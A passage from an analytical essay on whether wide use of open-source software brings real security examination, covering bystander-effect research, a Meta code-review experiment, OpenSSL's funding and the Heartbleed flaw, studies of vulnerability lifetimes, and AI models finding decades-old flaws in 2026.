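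Evidence from real emergencies looks more hopeful than the laboratory results. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied 219 surveillance-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. At least one did so in 90.9% of cases. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody intervened by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

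These results are compatible with the laboratory experiments, because Philpot's team didn't test whether each person was less likely to act when others were present. Roughly three quarters of the people in the recordings did nothing, but the victim usually got help anyway. The researchers counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as help. The cameras covered city centres and nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The study was also observational, so something else about crowded places might explain the higher odds of someone helping.

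The recordings are a poor guide to code, though. The bystanders could see the fight and could intervene with a gesture that took a few seconds. Having many bystanders protects a victim when each has a small but real chance of acting, and it isn't obvious that each user of a package has even a small chance of checking it.

### A named reviewer at Meta

The closest experiment in software took place at Meta, where engineers send each change to a reviewer before it goes into the shared code. They can choose a person, or a whole team if, for instance, the change affects another department's code and they don't know who there understands it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were each thinking that "someone else will probably review this". They had found no research on the bystander effect in software engineering, apart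 from a remark that it might be a problem in code review.

Meta already had a program that ranked likely reviewers for each change, mostly by how often they did reviews and how familiar they were with the author's work. In spring 2023, Rigby's team randomly split about 12,500 authors in half. For one half, changes assigned only to a team went out as usual. For the other half, the program also named a reviewer for those changes, chosen at random from its top three candidates.

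Naming a reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. This includes waiting and reading, but not the time an author spends reworking the code. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time looking at each change, so there was no sign that they were rushing. One developer worried that the new assignments would take time from other reviews, but Rigby's team found no significant slowdown for changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then made the new system standard for every change assigned only to a team.

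This is good evidence that naming a person helps, but it is less clear why. The named engineer may have felt more responsible. She may also have stopped assuming that a colleague had started the review. Or the program may have solved the problem strangers face in the volunteer's dilemma, where each is willing to act but they can't agree on who should. All three would make reviews faster.

The experiment also measured delay, in a setting where neglect was unlikely. Meta adds a change to the shared code only after at least one reviewer has accepted it, so an author whose change sits unread has a reason to press someone to review it. If nobody does a whole-system audit, the package still works and nobody's work is held up, so nobody has the same reason to press for one. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore do far more damage to audits than to reviews at Meta, but we can't estimate how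 much from the 11.6%.

Meta could also choose reviewers from its own paid staff, but a company can't assign another company's engineer to audit a package they both use. The named reviewers finished sooner, but the experiment didn't record whether they found more flaws.

### What popularity is worth as evidence

Suppose a package has 10,000 users, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of auditing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Anyone who knew this could reasonably skip the audit.

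Now suppose every user reasons this way, and each one's chance of auditing the package falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance that nobody audits it is then 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so relying on the other users is safe only if most of them aren't doing the same.

The chance that nobody has audited a package is roughly e^(−Np), where N is the number of users, p is each user's chance of auditing it, and Np is the expected number of audits. The expected number was ten in the first case and one in the second. If p falls in inverse proportion to N, Np stays the same however popular the package is. A package with a million users is then no more likely to have been audited than one with 10,000, so its popularity is not evidence that anyone has checked it. The seizure experiment came close to this, since the victim had about an 85% chance of getting help by the end of the fit whether one, two or five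 people were listening.

The 0.005% also depends on users deciding independently whether to audit the package. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the package is one that nobody will ever audit, perhaps because it is too dull or uses an old language that few people understand. Then the chance that nobody has audited it is at least 5%, however many users it has, which is about a thousand times the first estimate.

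Searching for a published audit might take a user half an hour, and it is much more informative than counting the software's other users. If the expected number of audits is one, there is a 63% chance that somebody has done one. If nine in ten auditors then publish their results, a user who searches properly and finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 10%.

Wide use is good evidence that a program lacks some kinds of flaw. A bug that crashes a program once in every million uses will cause about one crash a day if 10,000 people each use the program 100 times a day. If a year goes by without any crashes, the bug almost certainly isn't there.

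But ordinary use does not reveal a flaw that only a deliberately crafted message can trigger, because ordinary users never send one. A year without trouble is just as likely whether or not the flaw is there, so a user who thought there was a 10% chance of such a flaw at the start of the year should still think so at the end. This is as true with ten million users as with ten. The Log4j flaw went unreported for more than eight years while a great many programs used the package without trouble.

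Attackers send crafted messages and prefer popular targets, so a long period without a known break-in is some evidence that a widely used program is secure. The evidence is weak, because an attacker who is quietly copying data wants the program to keep running normally, and the victims may never find out.

People who call a package "battle-tested" may be confusing two kinds of evidence. Millions of users have tested whether it does its ordinary job, which is useful to know, but most of them have never tested whether someone could make it do something else.

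### What developers say they assume

People often say that open-source users behave like bystanders. In a widely quoted passage of *Open-Source Security*, a shorter version of the article on the digital commons, Sharma (2022) writes that companies can profit from open source without spending anything to improve it, and that psychologists call this the bystander effect. That describes free riding, though, and Sharma describes the bystander effect only in the next sentence. A company might well show both, but Sharma is making an argument and doesn't measure either.

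Evidence from developers is thin. The most relevant is *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey of developers who use the programming language Rust. It reports why some of them rarely or never review the packages they depend on. In 32 responses, developers said they trusted the projects, community and tools around Rust to provide security, although some thought this trust might be misplaced. In 29, they said reviewing every change in a package was hard. In nine, they argued that open-source contributors are volunteers, so nobody should expect such work from them without a support contract.

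The 32 responses come closest here to the assumption that someone has already checked, but a developer can trust the Rust community without believing that anybody has audited a particular package. She might just expect people to fix flaws quickly once they find them. The 29 responses about difficulty seem to come from users who know that the work hasn't been done and don't want to do it. The similar totals suggest that both attitudes are common, but counting the reasons people give doesn't show which one kept people from checking.

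Other research shows that developers pay attention to reputation. *Trusting code in the wild* (2023) cites studies finding that developers may decide whether to accept new code based on how trustworthy its maintainers seem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Trust in the Software Ecosystem* (2022) lists reputation and popularity among the factors organisations consider when choosing whose software to use. These findings don't show that people treat popularity as a substitute for an audit, because there can be sensible reasons to prefer popular software, such as better documentation or a lower risk that its maintainers will abandon it.

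Even recent attempts to quantify trust rely on few people's opinions. *DCI* (2026) presents an index that scores packages on nine factors, including reputation, and weights them using a survey of ten developers. *DCI* also reports that developers remain unsure which factors matter most.

A more direct survey would name a package, ask its users whether and when anyone had audited it, and compare their answers with the public record. No such survey seems to exist. It would show whether people wrongly believe the package has been audited, but not whether that belief stops them from checking, and asking them might not settle that. When Darley and Latané questioned their students afterwards, those in the larger groups said they had known other people were listening but that this had not affected what they did. The helping rates suggest otherwise. Developers may be just as unaware of what influences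 them, so it would be better to watch what they do, for example by showing half of a company's engineers a "no audit on record" notice and counting how many in each half then open the code.

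## OpenSSL before Heartbleed: what the money paid for

Projects that maintain shared components rarely publish who pays them and for what. OpenSSL is an exception, because Steve Marquess, who raised its money, wrote about its finances in detail a few days after the Heartbleed flaw became public in April 2014. Readers can therefore use the record of one real project to test two explanations for why shared software goes unexamined, free riding and the belief that someone has already checked the code.

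OpenSSL encrypts data that travels between computers, such as the card number a shopper sends to a website. Tim Hudson and Eric Young wrote the original code, a package named SSLeay, in Australia in the 1990s because US law barred companies from exporting strong encryption. They left for a security company in 1998, and the volunteers who carried on renamed the package OpenSSL. According to a 2014 BuzzFeed feature reproduced on dotat.at, the code grew from 165,000 lines at the start to 456,332 fifteen years later, an average of 1,575 new lines a month.

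### A small consulting business

Marquess, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, set up the OpenSSL Software Foundation in 2009 to raise money for the developers. In *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, an essay that Zeus News reprinted, he wrote that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned most of its income by selling support contracts and programming work, some of it at $250 an hour. In the five years since he founded it, its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in any year.

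The $2,000 a year in donations became famous, and some writers took it for the whole budget. In *Quality Software Costs Money*, Poul-Henning Kamp, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, calculated that it would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's attention for more than half a million lines of code. Kamp knew that the foundation also sold consulting, but he left that out. His calculation fits the donations, but the project had far more money. According to BuzzFeed, the foundation's bill for outside testing of its government-approved code alone was hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If the bill was $200,000, the donations would have covered 1% of it.

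Still, very few people worked on the code. Only Stephen Henson, a British mathematician, worked on it without another regular job. He made 60% of the changes, twice as many as the next most active developer, Andy Polyakov. The project's website named seven active contributors, but until late April 2014 the list was out of date and included at least one person who had died. John Erickson, community manager of the OpenSSL Foundation, reviewed the project's records for a 2026 talk and found that about five people contributed in a typical month before Heartbleed. He estimated that only one and a half or two were actively maintaining the code. In some years, no one new joined. For comparison, The Register (2014) reported an estimate that writing OpenSSL from scratch would take 35 programmers three years and cost $15.7 million.

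Henson had earned about $20,000 a year before the foundation existed, according to one of BuzzFeed's sources. Marquess, one of hundreds of consultants on a military programme, was stunned to learn that he earned more than five times as much as Henson.

### Features, support and certificates

Marquess sorted the foundation's commercial work into four kinds.

| Work sold | What the buyer got | What other users got |
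|---|---|---|
| Yearly support contracts | A formal promise of help from the people who wrote the code | Repairs that the team would usually have made anyway, perhaps later |
| New features of general interest | A feature the buyer needed, such as TLS 1.2, a newer version of the rules for encrypted connections | The same feature, for nothing |
| Government validation | Code that met a US government standard for encryption | Little, and possibly worse code |
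| Private consulting | Help with the buyer's own equipment or modifications | Almost nothing |

All but a few customers paid for a specific result, not for managing releases, reviewing and reorganising code, or improving security. He named Qualys and PSW Group among the exceptions. In Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet*, he said that OpenSSL had never had a security audit, and that producing what customers had ordered left no room for one. "No one is hiring us to maintain the current code base," he told BuzzFeed.

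Some customers paid for features that everybody could use. A company that sponsored TLS 1.2 gave it to its competitors too, which simple free riding would not predict. But a company that needs a feature to win a $500,000 order will pay $50,000 for it even if its competitors also benefit. It can also see whether it got what it paid for. An audit, by contrast, changes nothing that the company's customers would notice. To decide what an audit is worth, the company has to guess how likely a serious flaw is, how likely an attacker is to find it, and how much the attack would cost.

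These contracts also made an audit harder, because they paid people to add code. A careful reader who got through 100 lines an hour would need about 4,560 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read all 456,332 lines. At the foundation's rate, that would cost $1.1 million, more than it had ever earned in a year. Just keeping up with the new lines would take about 16 hours a month.

Department of Defense agencies paid for government validation work on OpenSSL for about a decade. In this process, a joint US and Canadian body checks whether an encryption product meets the requirements of a standard called FIPS 140-2. It superficially resembled the outside examination that OpenSSL lacked. The work could be gruelling. On a Thursday in June 2006, the validators asked for a long list of changes by Monday, and Marquess believed that missing the deadline would add another three years.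 Henson, who was on holiday, worked through the night and sent a solution.

But the validators examined a separate component designed for use with OpenSSL, and they checked it against the requirements of the standard. In 2007 its users learned that its random number generator was faulty. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can predict, but testers need predictable output to compare with the right answer, so the developers had added code that made the generator predictable during tests. Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, pointed out that the tests then examined only the predictable version, so it was easy to miss that the ordinary one was not taking in fresh randomness properly. The developers had introduced the flaw while doing the work needed to pass the test. In an announcement forwarded by Metzger (2007) under the same title, Marquess told users that the validation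 rules did not allow the usual kind of patch.

In December 2013, two researchers found that one of the random number generators in the validated component could not work. OpenSSL said the bug showed that nobody had been using that generator. A sponsor had paid for it, and the component had passed validation with the generator included. The developers decided to remove it rather than fix it, since the algorithm had fallen into disrepute and any change to validated code was slow and expensive. Marquess thought that validation work did nothing for the overall quality of OpenSSL and took scarce people away from improving it.

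### How Heartbleed worked

A computer on an encrypted connection sometimes needs to check that the other computer is still there. With the heartbeat feature, it sends a short message along with the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL used the stated length without checking it against the message that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send a single letter, claim that it was 65,000 letters long, and get back the letter followed by about 65,000 characters of whatever was next to it in the server's memory.

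The heartbeat message stores its length in two bytes, which can hold a number up to 65,535, so the flaw revealed at most 64 kilobytes per request. An attacker could repeat the request, according to US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*. Much of the returned data was gibberish, but it could include passwords or the secret keys that protect a website's traffic. The attack normally left no trace.

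The fix needed only a few lines of code. A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two for the length of its payload and at least 16 of padding. If these 19 bytes plus the stated payload length exceed the number of bytes the server received, the stated length is false and the server should ignore the message.

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, had written the feature. He had also co-written the heartbeat specification, so he was as well placed as anyone to implement it correctly. His change went through several rewrites in December 2011 before Henson reviewed and accepted it at about 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve. The feature was released in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012 and was on by default. OpenSSL (2014) announced the repaired version on 7 April 2014, so the flaw had been in released versions for almost 25 months.

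The hour of the review gets a lot of attention. An audience member at Erickson's talk asked whether it had mattered, and Erickson, who was not present at the review, doubted that it had helped. Tiredness may explain why Henson didn't notice the missing check, but not why nobody else reported it in the next two years.

Older versions of OpenSSL did not have the flaw. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2014) that the affected versions had spread because security professionals had been urging developers to adopt newer encryption, so some of the most conscientious users were vulnerable. Many news reports said two thirds of websites used OpenSSL, but far fewer were open to attack. BuzzFeed cites a scan of 10,000 sites on 8 April, in which half used no encryption and 15% of the rest were vulnerable, about 7.5% of the total.

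### Two discoveries in two weeks

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014. Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) describes an interview in which he said he had been doing "laborious auditing" of the encryption code, line by line. He had become curious about the rest after serious flaws were found in Apple's encryption code in February and in GnuTLS, another free package, in March. On 2 April, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw using a new extension to their fuzzing tool, which automatically sends a program malformed messages to see how it reacts.

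More than 800 days passed between Henson's review and Mehta's discovery. If people had been looking at a steady rate that produced one discovery in that time, the chance of another in the next 12 days would have been about 1.5%. That a second discovery came so soon suggests that more people, or better tools, were looking in early 2014. Mehta thought so too, and also mentioned the new importance of encryption after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. The calculation leaves out anyone who found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, cites a search of recorded traffic from four large networks that found no Heartbleed attacks before the announcement, though it could have missed a few targeted ones.

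Mehta's discovery fits the idea that a whole-system audit is a best-shot good, since one skilled person reading the encryption code in order was enough. It also fits Olson's argument that a large user may provide a public good for everyone, because Google ran vulnerable versions of OpenSSL. But Mehta described his own curiosity and did not mention Google deciding that an audit was worth its cost.

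Schneier (2014) overstated the lack of scrutiny when he wrote, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, that no one took the time to review the code after its release, although thousands of large companies used it. Marquess pointed out that researchers had studied OpenSSL closely and published papers about it, and that any of them would have been proud to find this flaw. A group at Royal Holloway, University of London, was also studying the code and looking for bugs. But these researchers could each choose what to read, and someone looking for a weakness in an encryption method has little reason to study a routine that repeats a message back to its sender.

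People also regularly ran automatic tools on OpenSSL, and Wheeler explains why these missed Heartbleed. The commercial programs Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, which search source code for mistakes, would not have found it in their usual configurations. A free program, CQual++, could have, but apparently nobody tried it on OpenSSL until after the flaw was announced. Programmers also tend to test software with correct input, because ordinary users complain when that fails. Some use tools to find which lines their tests have never run, but these tools cannot detect that a necessary line is missing.

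### Would more money have prevented it?

Marquess blames the companies that put OpenSSL in the products they sell, and the governments that rely on it, for taking it without contributing. He directly addresses the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue. He wanted at least six people working on OpenSSL full time, and told BuzzFeed that a few million dollars a year would be plenty. At $250 an hour, six people each working 2,000 hours a year would cost $3 million a year, or $3,000 from each of the Fortune 1000.

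The difficulty, as Sharma describes it, is that somebody has to risk going first. A company that sent $3,000 alone would buy 12 hours of work, which would achieve little unless many others paid too. Yodaiken's *Economics of Free Software* reports that his firm tried OpenSSL's model of free code and paid consulting, starting in 1999, and couldn't make it work either.

According to Marquess's own essay, the foundation was short of people as well as money, which complicates the argument. It had about $100,000 of signed contracts that no qualified developer had time to work on. Customers had offered to pay more, and he had turned some requests away. He expected OpenSSL always to be short of people, because few programmers have the necessary skills and employers hold on to them.

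This does not refute him, because at $250 an hour the $100,000 bought only 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, and a developer with a job and a family will not resign for that. A steady salary might have persuaded someone, and it would also have let Henson stop looking for paid work. Kamp makes the same point about persuading programmers in general. Part of the shortage had other causes, though. Erickson thinks newcomers found cryptography and the project's mailing lists intimidating, and that the maintainers gave little thought to recruiting them.

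It is also unclear whether the largest users were making the calculation that economists describe. Since 2010, Kamp had been asking companies to pay for his work on Varnish, a free program that speeds up websites. Smaller firms paid, but only one of the big companies that depended on it most did. This is the opposite of Varian's model, in which the user with the most at stake does the work. Kamp thinks the head of a small company probably knows which free software it uses, while in a large company the request gets lost before it reaches anyone who can approve it.

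### Complexity and poor upkeep

In April 2014, Kamp argued in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, that the problem was OpenSSL itself. He called the code a mess, the documentation misleading and the default settings deceptive. Nobody had ever really been in charge, he wrote, so OpenSSL had become a dumping ground for prototypes of cryptographic inventions. In his later article he complained that it still supported long-outdated systems and that its bug tracker was "write-only", meaning that people filed reports and nobody read them.

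Developers of the OpenBSD operating system agreed that the code needed a clean-up. They made their own copy, LibreSSL, and deleted about 90,000 lines in a week without changing how it ran, according to BuzzFeed. That was about a fifth of the total. At 100 lines an hour, auditing those lines would have taken 900 hours and cost $225,000 at the foundation's rate. A programmer's blog post about the clean-up, on earthli, describes leftover code for a compiler once used on old Macintosh computers, and settings that nobody could have been testing, because turning them off made the program crash at once.

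Complexity helps to explain why the tools missed the bug. Wheeler calls it the fundamental reason, because a tool had to follow data through several layers of code to see that the length came from an untrusted source. Complexity explains much less about why the review missed it. The heartbeat feature was new code, and the message it handled included its own length. Kaminsky (2014), a security researcher, complained that finding the bug should not have taken years and one of the best people in the field. A reviewer could have asked whether the length was correct without understanding the other 450,000 lines.

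Marquess's and Kamp's explanations overlap, because customers paid for additions and nobody paid for removing old code. But a few OpenBSD volunteers deleted 90,000 lines in a week, so lack of money cannot be the whole reason that OpenSSL's developers hadn't done so. OpenSSL had users on many operating systems, though, while the volunteers were cleaning the code for their own. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography*, Kehrer and Gaynor (2026), who maintain a Python package that relies on OpenSSL, describe it before 2014 as "under-maintained and languishing". They write that it got a real code review process only after Heartbleed, and that the problems they see in it now do not come from a lack of money.

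### What users believed

Nobody seems to have asked OpenSSL's users before April 2014 whether they thought anyone had audited it, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence concerns the government certificate. In 2006, Marquess corrected someone in *FIPS 140-2 Validation Revoked* who had said that OpenSSL was certified. He explained that only the separate component had been validated, and that people often confused the two. Anyone who took the claim literally would have believed that government-approved testers had examined all of OpenSSL. But people who said it was certified may have been speaking loosely, and the exchange doesn't show that anyone skipped an audit because of the confusion.

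Even an expert could be wrong about who maintained the code. Green had publicly criticised OpenSSL and knew its code was poor, but he told BuzzFeed that he didn't learn it had just one full-time developer until he met Marquess in a Maryland bar in December 2013.

Other observers described users who had not thought about audits at all. A list of reasons for using OpenSSL in CircleID (2014) began and ended with "It's free", with its speed and licence in between. Kamp guessed that more than one person had thought "Nobody ever got fired for using OpenSSL". That is closer to diffusion of responsibility, since a manager who chooses what everyone else chooses can expect to share the blame if it goes wrong. Marquess suspected that many people never thought about OpenSSL because they don't see and touch it as they do their web browsers.

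People's behaviour after the announcement gives some evidence of why OpenSSL had received so little money. Marquess told Communications of the ACM that before Heartbleed people would agree that OpenSSL was important and move on, but afterwards they called him to tell him how critical it was. In about a week the foundation received some 200 donations from around the world, most of them for $5 or $10. They totalled $9,000, more than four times what it usually received in a year and enough to pay for 36 hours of work at its rate. Many of these donors may have just learned how few people maintained the code, in which case ignorance was part of the reason they hadn't given before. Companies gave larger sums later in 2014, which paid for an audit, but their motives are harder to infer because Heartbleed had also shown them how much they stood to lose.

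## Does wide use bring more examination?

OpenSSL had an enormous number of users and very few people reading its code, but it is one project, and it became famous because something went wrong. To learn whether wide use usually brings examination, researchers would need to know, for many components, how many people use each one and how many hours skilled people have spent searching it for flaws. They can estimate the number of users, but hardly anybody records the hours, because someone who searches a package for a month and finds nothing usually has no reason to tell anyone. So researchers have used other measures, such as how many flaws people report, how old those flaws are and how many developers have worked on the code.

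### Fewer flaws, or fewer people looking

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software gets more secure with age. They collected 140 security flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They then read old versions of the code to find which release introduced each flaw. Of the 140, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the first release they studied.

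People reported 39 of those 87 flaws in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half, and 15 in the last. If the many-eyes claim is right, reports should decline like this, since a fixed stock of flaws shrinks as people find them. But Raymond said that almost every problem would get a clear description quickly, and the median flaw here lasted at least 2.6 years.

The count could also have fallen because fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. If search time had dropped by 60% while the flaws stayed just as easy to find, the number of reports would have fallen from 39 to about 16, close to the 15 they counted.

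They were partly answering Rescorla, who argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and people find and fix ten a year. After five years it still has 950, and the next searcher's job is about as easy as the first one's. If it had started with only 50 flaws, the same effort might have removed most of them. So the safety gained from extra readers depends on how many flaws the program has, which nobody knows.

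### Comparing crowds of different sizes

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, giving 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. On average, Firefox flaws did not last as long as OpenBSD flaws. They suggest that this may be because Firefox has a much larger developer community, releases several test versions and has a mature system for tracking bugs. This favours the many-eyes claim, but Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code as OpenBSD.

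Firefox's higher flaw density doesn't necessarily mean its code is worse, because the density counts only flaws that somebody found. A browser that thousands of people search for flaws will show more of them per line than an equally bad program that nobody searches. Firefox's short flaw lifetimes are ambiguous too, because a flaw can't be older than the code it is in, so a project that often rewrites its code will have mostly young flaws.

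Meneely and Williams ran into the same difficulty in a 2009 study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as shipped in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have had a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This result is often cited against Linus's law, but someone who changes a file adds to it and may never read the rest. Programmers also tend to change central, complicated files most often, and people looking for flaws have good reason to study those same files.

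The number of developers working on a file may even be a result of its flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another program for running websites. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people writing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. If more reports bring in more people to fix them, a file with many flaws will end up with many developers, even if the extra developers don't add flaws.

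Bug bounty data come closer to a count of the people looking for flaws. In a 2017 study of 35 public bounty programs, Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls faster than the rewards rise. Researchers therefore do better by moving to newly launched programs. This supports Raymond's point about variety. It also suggests that even paid researchers move away from old code, where a whole-system audit would be most useful.

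Recent work doesn't settle whether wide use brings more examination. In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) found that 4,033 bounty reports covered only 701 projects, on a site with more than 200 million active repositories (places where a project keeps its code). Most of those repositories are surely too small to matter, so the comparison exaggerates the neglect. The reports also leave out cases where people looked and found nothing. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that compares hours of skilled examination with popularity across many packages.

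### How old flaws are when people find them

If many people were examining popular code, they should find its flaws soon after the code is written. Several teams have measured how old flaws are when found, usually by identifying the lines that a fix changed and tracing when those lines were first written.

The 2019 study *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* applies this method to 549 repaired flaws in Android, Google's phone system. It gives a minimum and a maximum, because a repair may change lines of different ages. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated the time before disclosure in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). GitHub says its figure is probably too long, because it counts every version that a notice lists as possibly affected. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) drew on 31,267 reports about packages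 in ten programming languages. In a large 2022 study of open-source projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the average lifetime of flaws from the ages of the lines that each repair touched.

| Study | Code | Typical lifetime of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD version 2.3 | Median of at least 2.6 years |
| *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* | Android | Average of 2.4 to 3.7 years |
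| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Projects on GitHub | 4.2 years |
| Akhavani and colleagues | Packages in ten languages | Average of 2.3 to 4 years, depending on the package collection |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Large open-source projects | Average of about 4 years, from about 2 for Chromium to about 7 for OpenSSL |

Flaws in widely used code commonly last for years. They last more than three times as long in OpenSSL as in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. Both have a vast number of users, so popularity can't explain the difference. Google's paid security staff might explain it, and so might Chromium's younger code.

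These averages are a weaker measure of neglect than they seem, because they include only flaws that somebody found. A package that nobody has examined contributes nothing to them. If someone then audits it and finds five flaws from its first release ten years ago, the average flaw lifetime goes up, even though the package has just been properly examined for the first time.

Akhavani and colleagues report that the number of vulnerable packages grew by 98% a year while the number of packages grew by 25%, and that the average lifetime of a flaw rose by 85% over the period (95% in their introduction). They take this as a sign of declining security, but I think they miss that a more serious search of old code would also produce more reports and older flaws. The package collections were getting older as well, which leaves room for older flaws. And in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages,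 nearly half of the reports concerned deliberately malicious packages, not flaws that reviewers had overlooked in good code.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. The share that survives t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average lifetime. With an average of four years, about one flaw in 500 would survive for 25 years. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, about three in 100 would. A project that started with 100 flaws could still have a few left after 25 years, even if people had been finding flaws at a steady rate.

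### The oldest flaws found in 2026

In 2026, searches with AI models turned up several flaws of about this age. Niels Provos describes one in *The Day After the Zero-Days* (2026). In November 1998 he added code to OpenBSD for a feature that lets a computer tell a sender which pieces of data have arrived. The code compared two numbers incorrectly, and incoming data with the right sequence numbers would crash the whole system. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw in April 2026, after 27 years. Provos had reviewed the code himself, and he calls OpenBSD "unusually scrutinized".

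*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes three flaws in OpenSSL that date from 1998 to 2000. (A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about.) One was already in the original SSLeay code. All three remained after the attention that followed Heartbleed, including the audit that companies paid for, though an audit may not cover every file.

Other flaws were found in code that machines had searched for years. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found severe flaws, some decades old, in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of computing time. Fuzzers, such as the tool that detected Heartbleed, don't understand the program, so running them is a different kind of examination from reading the code.

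Firefox has clearly been examined, but according to LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release, Firefox 150. That is about a year and a half's worth of flaws at the rate in Shi and colleagues' data, about 181 a year, although the two counts may treat groups of related flaws differently.

### Examined and missed

These cases suggest the main alternative to free riding and false assumptions as explanations. People may have examined the code but missed the flaws, because the flaws were hard to see or too few readers had the skill to find them.

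OpenBSD offers some evidence for this. Its developers carried out an extensive security audit before version 2.2 and repaired numerous flaws, yet version 2.3 still contained the 87 flaws that Ozment and Schechter traced back to it. Some may have been introduced between the two releases, or in outside programs that the auditors skipped. But the part of the system with the most reported flaws was a directory of the kernel, which an operating-system audit is unlikely to have skipped, and 15 of its 17 flaws dated from version 2.3 or earlier.

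The auditors can't have read everything carefully, though. Version 2.3 had about 10.1 million lines. At the 100 lines an hour I assumed for OpenSSL, reading them once would take 101,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Auditors have to choose what to read in a codebase that large, so a component can have been audited even though much of its code has never been read carefully.

Provos added his flawed code after that audit, so the auditors never saw it. He did examine the code himself, but authors are poorly placed to see their own mistakes, and the project may have been too busy for anyone to go back to it in the following years. He concludes that the 27 years he left the flaw in place show more about the limits of careful human review than his 30 years of finding flaws do.

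### Scarce expert hours

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, offers an explanation for much of this in his essay *The End of Security Through Obscurity*, which Sistany (2026) summarizes in *After Cheap Discovery*. Chlipala argues that few people are skilled enough to find serious flaws and turn them into working attacks, and that they spend their time where the market for zero-days makes it worthwhile. Most code was therefore safe because attacking it wasn't worth an expert's time. That protection disappears when AI models can search for flaws cheaply. Chlipala adds that defenders can also search their own code cheaply before releasing it.

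*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by someone who spent 15 years finding software flaws for a living, makes a similar case. For example, elite researchers learned the details of how programs draw fonts, a subject most of them found dull, because that knowledge let them break into web browsers. Meanwhile, many important but unglamorous programs had "never even seen a fuzzer".

On this account, wide use brings examination only if attackers have much to gain. A flaw in a browser lets an attacker into the computers of people worth spying on. A flaw in a package that formats dates may reach just as many computers but be worth little, because an attacker can do less with it. This is also a reason not to treat a long period without attacks as strong evidence that a package is secure, since attackers may have been busy with other targets.

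Chlipala's argument is better at explaining why nobody examined dull code than why flaws survived in Firefox or OpenSSL, which were valuable targets. For the shortage of experts to explain those flaws too, it would have to be because even a valuable target gets a limited number of expert hours, and experts stop when they find what they need. An attacker who needs one way into a browser has no reason to look for the other 270. This fits Mozilla's explanation that the best researchers find what fuzzers can't by reasoning about the source code, but that this work is slow and "bottlenecked on scarce human expertise".

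In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, the company AISLE disputes that skilled discovery is becoming cheap. It argues that the highest prices for exploits (working methods of attack) rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and are now between $7 million and $9 million. Prices don't usually rise like that for something anyone can make. AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer, but the rise still needs explaining. These prices are for the most valuable attacks on the best-defended products, so they may have risen because those products got harder to break into. They are weak evidence of what it costs to find a flaw in an ordinary package. A market that pays millions for the most valuable attacks also gives experts a reason to neglect everything else.

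### How to tell the two apart

A flaw's age alone isn't enough to tell how many people have examined the code. Suppose 20 people examined it and each had a 5% chance of spotting the flaw. The chance that all of them missed it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If only two people examined it and each had a 40% chance, the chance that both missed it is 0.6^2, also 36%. So an old flaw may have survived because it is hard to spot or because few people looked.

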